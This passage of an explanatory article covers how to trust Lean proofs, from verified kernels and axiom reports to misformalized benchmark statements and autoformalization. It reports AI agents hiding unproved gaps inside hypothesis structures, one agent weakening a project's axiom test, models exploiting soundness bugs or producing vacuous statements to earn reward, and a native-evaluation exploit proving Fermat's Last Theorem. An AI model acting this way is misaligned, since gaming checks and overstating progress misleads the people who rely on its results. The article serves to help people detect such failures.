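Some of the 36 entries are also closely related. The official kernel appears in two versions, and several other names appear both with and without a suffix. An earlier entry, sonanoda, was a modified copy of nanoda. Another, vow-lean-kernel, was written entirely by an AI agent, Claude Code. Its description calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepts two of the invalid proofs. As AI makes kernels easy to write, the number of kernels will become a less reliable guide to how many independent checks a recipient is getting.

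### Kernels with their own proofs of correctness

Testing can only find errors that somebody has thought of. A verified kernel comes with a formal proof that, for every possible input, it accepts only valid proofs. The strength of that guarantee depends on what "valid" means. A weaker guarantee is that Lean's written logical rules allow every proof the kernel accepts. A stronger one adds that the rules themselves can never lead to a contradiction.

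By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system such as Lean's logic can't prove its own consistency, so a proof in Lean that a Lean kernel will never accept `False` must assume something stronger than Lean's usual axioms. John Harrison faced the same limit when he used HOL Light to verify its own kernel. His paper *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* presents two consistency proofs done in HOL Light. One shows that HOL Light's usual logic is consistent, given an additional axiom about sets. The other needs no additional axiom but covers only a weaker logic, which lacks the axiom of infinity.

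The weaker result is still useful because, as Harrison notes, almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming variables, and such bugs produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. He also concedes that a soundness bug in HOL Light could make the correctness statements themselves false. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar co-wrote, avoids this problem because a different proof assistant checks its correctness proof, which extends down to the machine code.

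Rocq has a verified type checker for its core logic. While verifying it, its developers found that Rocq's official checker was rejecting some valid proofs, as they report in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*. This inconvenienced users but was not a soundness bug.

Lean has further to go, because nobody had fully worked out the theory of its rules. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presents the lean4lean kernel as the start of a remedy. It is written in Lean, so people can use Lean to prove things about it. The project sets out the rules formally, proves theorems about them, and proves that parts of the kernel follow them. A 2019 soundness proof on paper no longer applies directly because of newer features, including nested inductive types. According to the abstract of a January 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, nobody had yet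 formalised the soundness proof. Nested inductive types were also among the last parts missing from lean4lean's verification, so its proofs gave no protection against the Collatz bug.

In the arena in November, two newer verified kernels, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), accepted no invalid proofs and rejected no valid ones. Both declined the same nine tests, three invalid and six valid, which suggests that they share a design. One of the nine was a large export from the software project Cedar, so there are real proofs that they cannot check. Con-leche checked Mathlib in 17 minutes and con-ron in just under ten, both faster than the official kernel.

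These scores measure only how the programs behave, and the arena does not require its entries to come with a proof of correctness. Before trusting either kernel more because it is verified, a recipient should read its correctness theorem as carefully as any other formal statement. The main questions are whether the theorem covers all of Lean's logic, including nested inductive types, and whether it establishes consistency or only agreement with the written rules. If it establishes consistency, it must also state the extra assumption this requires.

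It also matters who checked the correctness proof. One of the arena's large valid tests is an export named con-leche, which presumably contains the project's own code and proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and con-leche all accept it. If the export does contain the correctness proof, nobody has to rely on con-leche to check the proof of its own correctness.

Even an excellent theorem about a kernel leaves other parts of the system to trust:

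- **The code that reads the input.** A kernel receives a proof as a file and has to turn it into terms. If that step confuses two names, the kernel may correctly check the wrong theorem. The correctness theorem has to cover this code explicitly, or it remains in the trusted base.
- **The compiler and runtime.** Con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and runtime unless its proof extends to machine code. The memory counter bug was in that runtime, and so was a buffer overflow described in April 2026 in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Con-ron depends on the Rust compiler instead, and on whatever connects the Rust program to the mathematical description that the theorem is about.
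- **The operating system and hardware.** A random memory error is unlikely to happen twice, so running the check on another machine deals with it. A deliberate attack on the hardware is harder to rule out.

Some proofs use native evaluation, in which Lean settles a calculation by running compiled code, so the compiler has to be right as well as the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used native evaluation in a short, bogus proof of the theorem. The axiom report listed an extra axiom for the calculation, so anyone who checked the report would have had a warning.

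Running both con-leche and con-ron guards against some of these risks, since a bug in Lean's runtime should not affect the Rust program. But if the two share a design and the correctness theorem is misstated, both may be wrong.

### Will AI keep finding flaws?

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that social processes are what make proofs credible. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, published in November 2026, DeMillo and Lipton see the summer's bugs as confirmation of that view. They argue that somebody has to check the checker, then the compiler that built it and the computer it runs on. They expect AI to write so many proofs that most flaws will go unnoticed. They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false lemma enters a shared library and everything later built on it may be worthless.

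DeMillo and Lipton are right that the chain of trust never ends, but some of the links they list are unnecessary. They say, for example, that a reader must trust the AI system's reasoning, although a kernel makes this unnecessary. Different kernels also rely on different compilers, so a fault in one compiler would not affect them all. DeMillo and Lipton blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with the official kernel, but the Lean team traced it to two unrelated bugs. The August flaw in the test for propositions would have been a better example for their argument.

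The volume argument is weaker than it looks, because once a kernel bug is fixed, a computer can recheck a million proofs without anyone inspecting them individually. It can then identify any that fail, along with the results that depend on them. A false lemma in a library could do a lot of damage in the meantime, but that damage would be traceable. Bugs that somebody has found and not reported are more worrying.

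In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post from September 2026, two formal methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas say they both expect AI systems to find more soundness bugs and use them to cheat. They have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof of a significant result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone discovers that it is flawed. Either a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the formal statement would count.

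Max is betting that it will happen. Companies are training models on Lean proofs, and models trained this way reliably learn to cheat when cheating works. He points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them, or found some because a model in training was already exploiting them.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for Mathlib, is betting against. He hopes that verified kernels and a wide variety of independent ones will make a successful attack impractical, but his bet does not depend on that. Any exploit has to pass through comparator's exported file, which is plain data that experts can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine in many ways. The Collatz file would have failed a very simple test of this sort. If its malformed definition had been written back out as ordinary Lean source, Lean would have reported an error before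 the definition reached the kernel.

Thomas's argument seems strong for short proofs. Kumar's file was a demonstration, and both its human reviewers and Claude could see that it cheated. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit inside an enormous submission, now that a model can produce 100 million lines of code. No one can read that much, so software would have to search it for anything suspicious, and the people writing that software would have to guess what kind of trick to look for.

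## Reading the axioms and finding hidden assumptions

Even a perfect kernel takes the axioms as given, so the recipient of a proof has to decide whether to accept them. For most Lean proofs, this means judging three standard axioms and then looking for anything the author has added. The axiom report shows only some of these additions.

### Lean's three standard axioms

The axiom `propext`, short for propositional extensionality, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other:

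```
propext : (a ↔ b) → a = b
```

For example, if n is a whole number, "n is even" and "n² is even" imply each other, so the axiom lets an author replace one with the other anywhere in a longer statement.

`Quot.sound` is about quotients, which mathematicians form by treating related objects as the same:

```
Quot.sound : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
```

Here `r` is a relation and `Quot.mk r a` is the class containing `a`. If `r` relates numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 7, `Quot.sound` makes the class of 4 equal to the class of 11. According to the *Axioms and Computation* chapter of Lean's introductory textbook, the rest of the quotient construction is weak without this axiom, because it would work even if every object stayed in a class of its own. `Quot.sound` also implies that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. People who think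 of functions as algorithms may not want this, since two different programs can compute the same outputs.

The third axiom is choice:

```
Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

`Nonempty α` is the proposition that the type `α` has at least one member. Given a proof of it, choice produces a member that does not depend on the example used in the proof. All proofs of `Nonempty α` are equal, so choice gives the same member for each of them, and Lean's rules leave open which member it is. The kernel does have to forbid extracting the example itself, because two equal proofs could then yield 3 and 5.

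Constructivists object to the axiom of choice because they hold that every meaningful theorem should have a direct computational interpretation, and choice supplies an object with no way of computing it. The textbook's example is a function `f` that never gives the same output for two different inputs. With choice, one can define a function that takes each output of `f` back to its input. Most mathematicians would accept this definition, but a constructivist would not, because there is no general way to program it. In Lean, authors must label such definitions `noncomputable`.

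Choice also leads to the law of the excluded middle, which states that for every proposition `p`, either `p` or its negation is true. This result is known as Diaconescu's theorem. To prove it, let U contain every proposition `x` for which "`x` is True, or `p` holds", and let V contain every `x` for which "`x` is False, or `p` holds". Neither collection is empty, so choice gives a member `u` of U and a member `v` of V. By the definitions, either `p` holds, or `u` is True and `v` is False. In the first case, the proof is done. In the second, `u` and `v` are different. But if `p` were true, U and V would both contain every proposition, so the other two axioms would make them equal and choice would give the same member for both. This contradicts `u` and `v` being different, so `p` must be false.

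Ordinary mathematics uses choice and the excluded middle freely, so most readers have no reason to reject a proof that depends on all three axioms.

### Reading an axiom report

An axiom report is a line of text for each theorem the reader asks about. The theorems below are examples from Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual:

```
'addThree' does not depend on any axioms
'simpleEquality' depends on axioms: [propext]
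'excludedMiddle' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
'two_eq_five' depends on axioms: [false_is_true]
```

`addThree`, a small program that adds 3 to a number, needs no axioms. `simpleEquality` shows that "P or False" is the same proposition as P, which requires `propext`, one of the three standard axioms. The excluded middle needs all three, as expected from its derivation, so none of these lines shows an unusual axiom.

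`two_eq_five` is a proof that 2 = 5. It depends on only one axiom, but the author declared that axiom, and it asserts `False`. The number of axioms is therefore not a measure of risk. The axiom report for Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, in which `_native` indicates compiled code.

The axiom report gives only the names of axioms, and an author can give an axiom any name. A reader who finds an unfamiliar name has to look up what the axiom states. Authors can store the expected report in the file, so that the build fails if a later change to a library makes the proof depend on another axiom.

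### How strong Lean's logic is

Some of Lean's assumptions never appear in an axiom report because they are part of its rules. The most important is an infinite hierarchy of universes. A universe is a type whose members are types, and each universe is a member of the next.

Most mathematics can rest on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the usual operations on smaller sets never reach it. The sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists lets us prove that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove on its own that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

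In his 2019 thesis, Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds, for every whole number n, the assumption that n inaccessible cardinals exist. He calls this a relatively weak assumption of its kind in the thesis abstract, which Broekhoff (2025) reproduces in *Don't trust, verify*. The assumption can't be weakened, because for every n one can construct, inside Lean, a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. As the previous section explained, this proof on paper doesn't directly cover some newer features of Lean.

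A proof that avoids the axiom of choice can still depend on strong assumptions. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that a type theory with the excluded middle and no choice can prove the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice.

Consistency alone does not make a system's theorems true. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, illustrate this by adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, so is the new system, but it proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent.

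For some conjectures, a Lean proof guarantees truth as long as Lean is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, a finite calculation would expose a counterexample, which Lean could verify. A Lean proof of the conjecture would then contradict that calculation, so if Lean is consistent and proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. The same reasoning works for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have found equivalent statements that a single counterexample would refute. It fails for the twin prime conjecture, which asserts that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, because no finite calculation could show that the pairs run out.

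Bresolin and Mamino prove a result that covers the twin prime conjecture too. Every statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Someone who accepts that set theory should therefore accept a valid Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. The theorem does not cover statements about all functions on the real numbers. It also relies on Carneiro's 2019 description of Lean's logic, so the same caution about newer features applies.

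### Gödel's limit

All of these guarantees are relative, since they show that Lean is consistent if some set theory is. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out an absolute guarantee. A consistent system can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs.

The argument uses a sentence G about numbers that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, a computer could check that proof, and the system could then prove that G is provable. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which is what G states. The system is strong enough to reproduce this reasoning, so if it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G and would be inconsistent.

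This is why a consistency proof for Lean needs a stronger assumption, as the previous section noted, and proving that assumption safe would need one stronger still. A proof inside Lean that Lean is consistent would show that Lean is inconsistent. The remaining evidence for Lean's consistency is indirect. Set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, and Lean's universes have a clear interpretation as increasingly large collections of sets.

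### If the axioms turned out to be inconsistent

If someone derived a contradiction from Lean's rules and its three standard axioms, every statement would have a valid Lean proof, and the kernel's acceptance of a proof would no longer be evidence that the theorem is true. Independent and verified kernels would have the same problem, because they all implement the same rules.

Mathematics as a whole would lose much less. By Carneiro's result, the contradiction would show that ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals was inconsistent, but ZFC itself might still be consistent. Logicians would look for the rule at fault, and Lean's developers could restrict it and recheck the stored proofs with the kernel. Per Martin-Löf made a similar repair in the 1970s. His first type theory had a type of all types, which was a member of itself. Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it,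 and Martin-Löf replaced the type with a hierarchy of universes like Lean's.

If the axioms turned out to contradict each other and had to be repaired, most proofs would probably survive, because ordinary arguments about primes or curves don't need assumptions as exotic as those behind the contradiction. A proof that no even number below a billion violates Goldbach's conjecture would be in little danger, since anyone can repeat the calculation. Proofs about very large infinite objects would be the most at risk. So would long AI-written proofs that nobody has understood, because there would be no independent argument to rely on until the axioms were repaired.

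### Custom axioms

Authors sometimes have a good reason to add an axiom. A new theorem may rest on a published result that nobody has translated into Lean. The author can declare that result as an axiom and check the rest of the argument. The axiom report then lists the assumption, so the reader can see that the theorem is conditional on it.

Lean can't check whether a new axiom is consistent with the existing ones, and a person can easily misjudge it. The manual gives an example from programming. Suppose a function `f` takes a list of items of any type and returns another list of the same type. If `f` has no way of telling what the items are, it can only drop, repeat or rearrange them. It should then make no difference whether one converts every item with a function `g` before or after applying `f`:

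f(convert every item of the list) = convert every item of f(the list)

This axiom contradicts the law of excluded middle, even though it sounds safe. Excluded middle lets us define a function `f` that returns an empty list if the items are natural numbers and leaves every other list unchanged. Suppose a list has one item that isn't a number, and `g` converts that item to 42. Converting first gives [42], which `f` then empties. Applying `f` first leaves the list unchanged, so converting it afterward gives [42]. The axiom requires both orders to give the same result, so it implies that an empty list equals [42], which is a contradiction.

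### Native evaluation

Some proofs require a long calculation, such as checking millions of cases. The kernel can do this, but slowly. Native evaluation is faster because it runs compiled code, and Lean then adds an axiom that asserts the result. According to Lean's manual, each calculation has had its own axiom since version 4.29. Older versions recorded them all under the name `Lean.trustCompiler`, which is the name to look for in older proofs. A separate kernel can't repeat the calculation because it has no access to Lean's compiler.

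When a proof uses native evaluation, the reader has to trust code in Lean's libraries as well as the compiler. The libraries give many functions a simple logical definition for use in proofs and a faster implementation for use in programs. Native evaluation runs the faster version, and Lean doesn't require a proof that the two agree. If they disagree on even one input, Lean can prove one answer through the kernel and a different one through native evaluation.

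Trail of Bits, a security company, found such an input while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review. The fault was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. When asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, its logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. A user could therefore prove with Lean's ordinary evaluator that the piece was empty, and prove with native evaluation that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction in one step.

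The editor showed its usual blue check marks beside the theorem. The kernel worked correctly, since it accepted a valid deduction from a false axiom. All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the bug report and fixed the remaining mismatch five days after the report. The axiom report listed the extra axiom, but a legitimate calculation would have added one of the same kind, so the reader still has to check whether the compiled code is correct.

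Authors can avoid the question by having the kernel do the calculation, though this can take a lot of work. Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, studied powerful numbers, which are divisible by the square of each of their prime factors. The conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A single kernel calculation up to 10^8 took 12.6 seconds, but at 10^9 it used too much memory to finish. So they split the work into 3,524 separate calculations, which together took about 46 hours of processor time. The final theorem covers every number up to 10^14 and depends only on the three standard axioms. An earlier search with ordinary software had reached 10^22, but anyone who relies on it has to trust an unpublished program.

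### Assumptions among the hypotheses

An author can also assume something without adding any axiom, by making it a hypothesis of the theorem. Here is an apparent proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which uses Mathlib:

```
theorem goldbach
    (partner : ∀ n : Nat, Even n → 2 < n →
      ∃ p : Nat, p.Prime ∧ (n - p).Prime) :
    ∀ n : Nat, Even n → 2 < n →
      ∃ p q : Nat, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
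  intro n heven hbig
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hq⟩ := partner n heven hbig
  have hpos := hq.pos
  exact ⟨p, n - p, hp, hq, by omega⟩
```

The last two lines of the statement correctly express Goldbach's conjecture, but the hypothesis `partner` assumes that every even number `n` above 2 has a prime `p` for which `n - p` is also prime. The proof uses `p` and `n - p` as the two primes, since they add up to `n`. But `partner` is Goldbach's conjecture in other words, so the theorem shows only that the conjecture implies itself.

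The kernel accepts the proof because the conclusion follows from the hypothesis `partner`. The proof contains no `sorry`, and the axiom report lists no axioms beyond the standard three. The report would have listed `partner` if the author had declared it as an axiom, but a hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement, which the report does not cover. Comparator would catch the problem if the recipient's challenge file stated the conjecture without `partner`, because the two statements would not match.

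Many hypotheses are legitimate. Mian and Siddique first proved their result for numbers up to 10^12 under a hypothesis called `hall`, which states that all 320 calculations for that range succeed. This let them check the main argument in seconds. A separate file then proves `hall`, so the final theorem no longer assumes it. A reader should check whether each hypothesis of the final theorem is part of the original problem or still has to be proved.

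Hypotheses are harder to spot when an author bundles several of them into a structure, a Lean type with named fields. The theorem may then have one harmless-looking hypothesis whose fields contain the difficult part of the proof.

### How one project's gaps moved into hypotheses

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* shows how easily this happens in a large project whose Lean code comes entirely from AI agents. On April 15, 2026, the project merged a classical theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. An automated issue tracker flagged the missing proof, and the project reversed the change the same day. On April 16, the team made the unproved theorem an explicit hypothesis and added an automatic axiom test. The explicit hypothesis disclosed the gap openly, and the finished main theorem does not use the classical result. But the change also removed the gap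 from the axiom report while the theorem was still unproved, and the paper acknowledges that the new test cannot detect such hypotheses.

Other assumptions were less obvious. The intermediate theorem `selfImprovement` took the structure `SelfImprovementBridgePackage` as a hypothesis, and one field of that structure supplied the conclusion. The proof returned that field and ignored a hypothesis it should have needed. It took 31 days for the problem to be identified in an issue. Another assumption, an inequality that agents introduced in May, turned out to be false in general. A theorem with a false hypothesis can be valid but useless, because nobody can ever apply it.

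These assumptions made the project look nearly finished when it was not. On April 29 only one explicit `sorry` remained in the code, but 114 of the 283 target statements were not yet fully formalized. When the agents restored the intended statements in May, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from one to ten. The project introduced two scanners, one for hypotheses that resemble the conclusion and one for suspicious words such as "Bridge" and "Package" in the names of definitions. The team ran the second scanner on old versions of the code, and it flagged 63 statements in the May 6 version and none in versions from May 11 onwards. An agent could evade this scanner by choosing a blander name, so reviewers still had to read the mathematics.

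In a separate incident on May 20, while `selfImprovement` depended on an unfinished lemma, an AI agent weakened the axiom test. An audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and the change never reached the main version of the code. The project already loaded the instructions for its AI reviewers from a branch that a proposed change could not edit, but it kept the lists of expected axioms in an ordinary Lean file that the agent could change.

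Two hypotheses in the formal theorem, both about a sampling parameter k, correct the published version. The published conditions allow k = 0 in one special case, but the error bound contains a factor of k², so the theorem would imply perfect agreement in that case. The project found a simple counterexample, and the formal theorem requires k to be positive. The paper also required only that k be at least as large as a certain product, but a later step in the proof needs k to be at least 400 times that product, so the formal theorem requires this. An automatic scanner could not have distinguished these corrections from shortcuts. A coauthor of the original paper checked them against the published mathematics.

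## How a formal statement can differ from the intended problem

The kernel can't detect a misformalization, because it receives only the formal statement and a proof term. An author can copy the original problem into the file as a comment, but Lean discards comments before the kernel checks the proof.

Some misformalizations make a statement false, and others make it easier than the intended problem. A false statement should have no valid proof, so once a proof has been accepted, the main concern is errors that make the statement easier. For a claimed disproof, the main concern is errors that make the statement false, since a forgotten condition can turn a true conjecture into a false statement that is easy to refute.

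### Conventions for undefined operations

In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 has no value. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib's designers had to choose one, and they chose 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, and the square root of a negative real number is 0. Lean accepts both of these lines:

```
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := div_zero 1
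```

These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, because the theorems that would clash with them carry an extra condition. Mathlib's rule that (a / b) · b = a, for example, requires that b is not 0. But the conventions do change what statements mean:

```
theorem has_solution : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

A mathematician would read this as "the equation 1/x = 0 has a real solution", which is false, but in Lean the statement is true, with the solution x = 0.

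*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the 2026 audit that also described the `apply?` bug, found real cases of this kind, including one in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems. The original problem defines M as the numbers of the form a² + 1 and N as those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The answer is that N contains all of M and also the number 1. The Lean version does the subtraction in the natural numbers, where b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4. N therefore no longer contains 1 or 2, but M still contains 2, so the formal statement is false.

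### Missing and contradictory hypotheses

An olympiad problem from 1991 takes 997 points in the plane, joins every two of them with a line segment and colours the midpoints red. The task is to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. The benchmark CombiBench originally stated it like this:

```
theorem apmo_1991_p2 (points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) :
    (red_points points).card ≥ 1991
```

In plain words, the formal statement is that any list of 997 points produces at least 1,991 red points. This is false because a list can repeat a point, and if all 997 entries are the same point, there is only one red point. The corrected version requires the points to be different, which a human reader of the original would have assumed without noticing.

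A missing condition can also make the hypotheses contradict each other. Another FormalMath problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version forgets the word "positive", and two lines are then enough to prove it:

```
theorem divides_term (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
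    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

In Mathlib, 0 has an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the sum is 0. But 2⁰ is 1, so the hypothesis `ha` implies that 0 = 1. No sequence satisfies this hypothesis, so the theorem is vacuous, meaning it is true only because it applies to nothing. An early CombiBench problem about repeating words had a similar flaw. It required that no number below N be a period of the word, but 0 counts as a period of every word.

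People can disagree about whether a formal statement is missing a hypothesis. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a textbook claim that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook does not state its assumption that the matrices are invertible. An AI system translated the claim literally, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample to the translated statement. Three human reviewers scored the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

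The audit in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* seems to be wrong about one example. Given a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, the exercise is to find a subspace that meets the null space of T only at 0 and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", a condition the paper calls essential. But the axiom of choice implies that every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space meets both requirements, so the Lean theorem is true and more general than the exercise.

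### Wrong domains, swapped quantifiers and misleading definitions

A benchmark problem asks for the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5. With the type of n written out, the Lean version is:

```
theorem smallest : IsLeast {n : ℕ | 1 / 2 < n / 9} 5
```

Because n is a natural number, Lean rounds the result of each division down to a natural number, so 1/2 becomes 0 and n/9 stays at 0 until n reaches 9. The smallest solution is therefore 9, and the statement is false. It would have been correct if the fractions had been rational numbers.

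The order of "for all" and "there exists" matters just as much. Compare these two statements about sums of squares:

```
∃ k : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ f : Fin k → ℕ, n = ∑ i, f i ^ 2
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ k : ℕ, ∃ f : Fin k → ℕ, n = ∑ i, f i ^ 2
```

The upper line means that some fixed k is enough for every number. Lagrange proved in 1770 that k = 4 works. In the lower line k can depend on n, so writing n as 1² + 1² + … + 1² proves it. The two lines contain the same symbols, and a quick reader could easily mistake one for the other.

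Zhang and colleagues found a quantifier error in the formal translation of a theorem about when a complex function g has a logarithm. One condition of the theorem is that g sends every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The translation required only that *some* shrinkable loop exist at the right point, and a loop that stays at that point always qualifies. This effectively removes the condition, so the formal statement implies that g(z) = z has a logarithm on the plane without 0, which is false.

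A definition can also fail to match its name:

```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

theorem no_odd_perfect : ∀ n, Odd n → 1 < n → ¬ IsPerfect n
```

The theorem looks like an answer to the ancient question of whether an odd number can be perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. For example, 6 is perfect because 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. But `n.divisors` includes n itself, so the sum exceeds n whenever n is above 1. Even 6 isn't perfect under this definition, and the theorem is trivial. Someone who read only the theorem, and not the definition above it, would have no reason to suspect this.

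Translators also drop parts of a problem. In a 1983 olympiad problem, solvers must prove an inequality and determine when its two sides are equal. Several versions of miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 olympiad-level problems, include only the inequality.

### How common the errors are in benchmarks

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* looked for such errors in five Lean benchmarks. Its programs read each statement after Lean has made every detail explicit. When one of them finds a division, for example, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor isn't 0, and it issues a warning if it fails. Others search for a counterexample among small values, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. They produced 4,833 findings, of which the main kinds were:

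| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Division that may be by zero | 1,518 |
| Natural-number subtraction that may stop at 0 | 796 |
| Functions such as square root that may be outside their usual domain | 540 |
| Whole-number division that may round | 538 |
| Axioms added to the problem files | 199 |
| Counterexamples | 79 |

Most of these findings are warnings that someone still has to judge. For 398 of them (399 in one passage of the paper), the programs produced a Lean-checkable proof of the defect, such as a counterexample or a contradiction between hypotheses.

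Half of the 398 defects are the added axioms, all in the benchmark ProverBench. These are serious, because a solver can cite them instead of proving anything, but they are not translation errors. The audit also counted 13 released versions of the five benchmarks separately, seven of them versions of miniF2F, so the same faulty problem can appear several times in the total. FormalMath gives a cleaner figure, with 141 certified defects in 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40 problems.

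However, the programs can't check whether a statement captures the intended idea, and human readers find far more errors. *ReForm* (2025), a paper about an AI translation system, reports that experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written formal statements and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate problems. The audit's programs certified only five defects in the original ProofNet. The two versions of ProofNet may differ slightly, but not enough to explain such a large gap.

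Faulty statements can raise or lower an AI system's score. The audit tested two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, on 20 problems with certified defects that made them unprovable. Neither prover solved any. After people corrected the statements, the provers solved three and two, respectively. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and the provers tested on ProofNet scored lower on a corrected version. The experiment with 20 problems is small, but it shows that a benchmark score can be wrong even if the kernel has checked every proof correctly.

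### How autoformalization works

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language by an AI system. A simple system produces the Lean statement in a single attempt. A more elaborate one, such as the agent that Zhang and colleagues built around GPT-5.2, works roughly as follows:

1. It reads the problem and works out which mathematical concepts it involves.
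2. It looks up Mathlib's names and exact definitions for those concepts. If Mathlib lacks a concept, someone has to write a definition first.
3. It drafts a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The agent can request a first draft from a smaller model trained specially for this.
4. It compiles the draft. If Lean reports an error, the agent edits the statement and tries again.
5. When the draft compiles, a judge compares it with the original problem. The judge may be a person, but it is usually another language model.

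Only the comparison in the last step tests what the statement means. Compiling tests whether the names exist and the types fit together, so `theorem t : True := by sorry` compiles no matter what problem it is supposed to translate. Zhang and colleagues found translations whose whole statement was `True`.

If developers reward a system for every statement that compiles, the reward does not favor faithful statements. The system may even learn to avoid them, since leaving out a difficult condition removes a chance of a type error. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that models trained this way can discover degenerate statements that pass the compiler.

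Rewarding statements that can be proved favours easy ones. Suppose a system translates a hard theorem 100 times, and 90 of the translations are faithful but too hard for the available prover, while the other 10 are vacuous. If the developers keep only what the prover can prove, they keep the 10 vacuous statements and discard the 90 faithful ones. Developers of training data therefore use additional filters. According to *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), these include quality scores from a language model, searches for contradictory hypotheses, and a judgment of whether the whole statement is faithful. Developers can use these filters to decide whether to keep a statement, but not to find which part of it is wrong.

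Compiler feedback has a similar effect even without training. An agent can often remove an error message by removing the condition that caused it. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages and no other tools, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203 out of 227, and the number that their judges accepted as faithful rose from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled but the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76.

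Statements that came out of long repair sessions were rarely accepted. Among runs with compiler feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of the statements that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder problems naturally take longer, so the repairs didn't necessarily cause the lower acceptance rate, but a recipient who can see the log can easily use the number of steps to decide which statements to read first.

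### How often AI translations are faithful

How often AI translates a statement faithfully depends heavily on the model, the material and the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested translations of 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 points out of 10. Three human reviewers then checked a random sample, and the automatic verdict matched their majority in 54 of 59 cases. Most of the mistakes were rejections of translations that the reviewers considered correct. The reviewers confirmed about 96% of the acceptances but only about 80% of the rejections.

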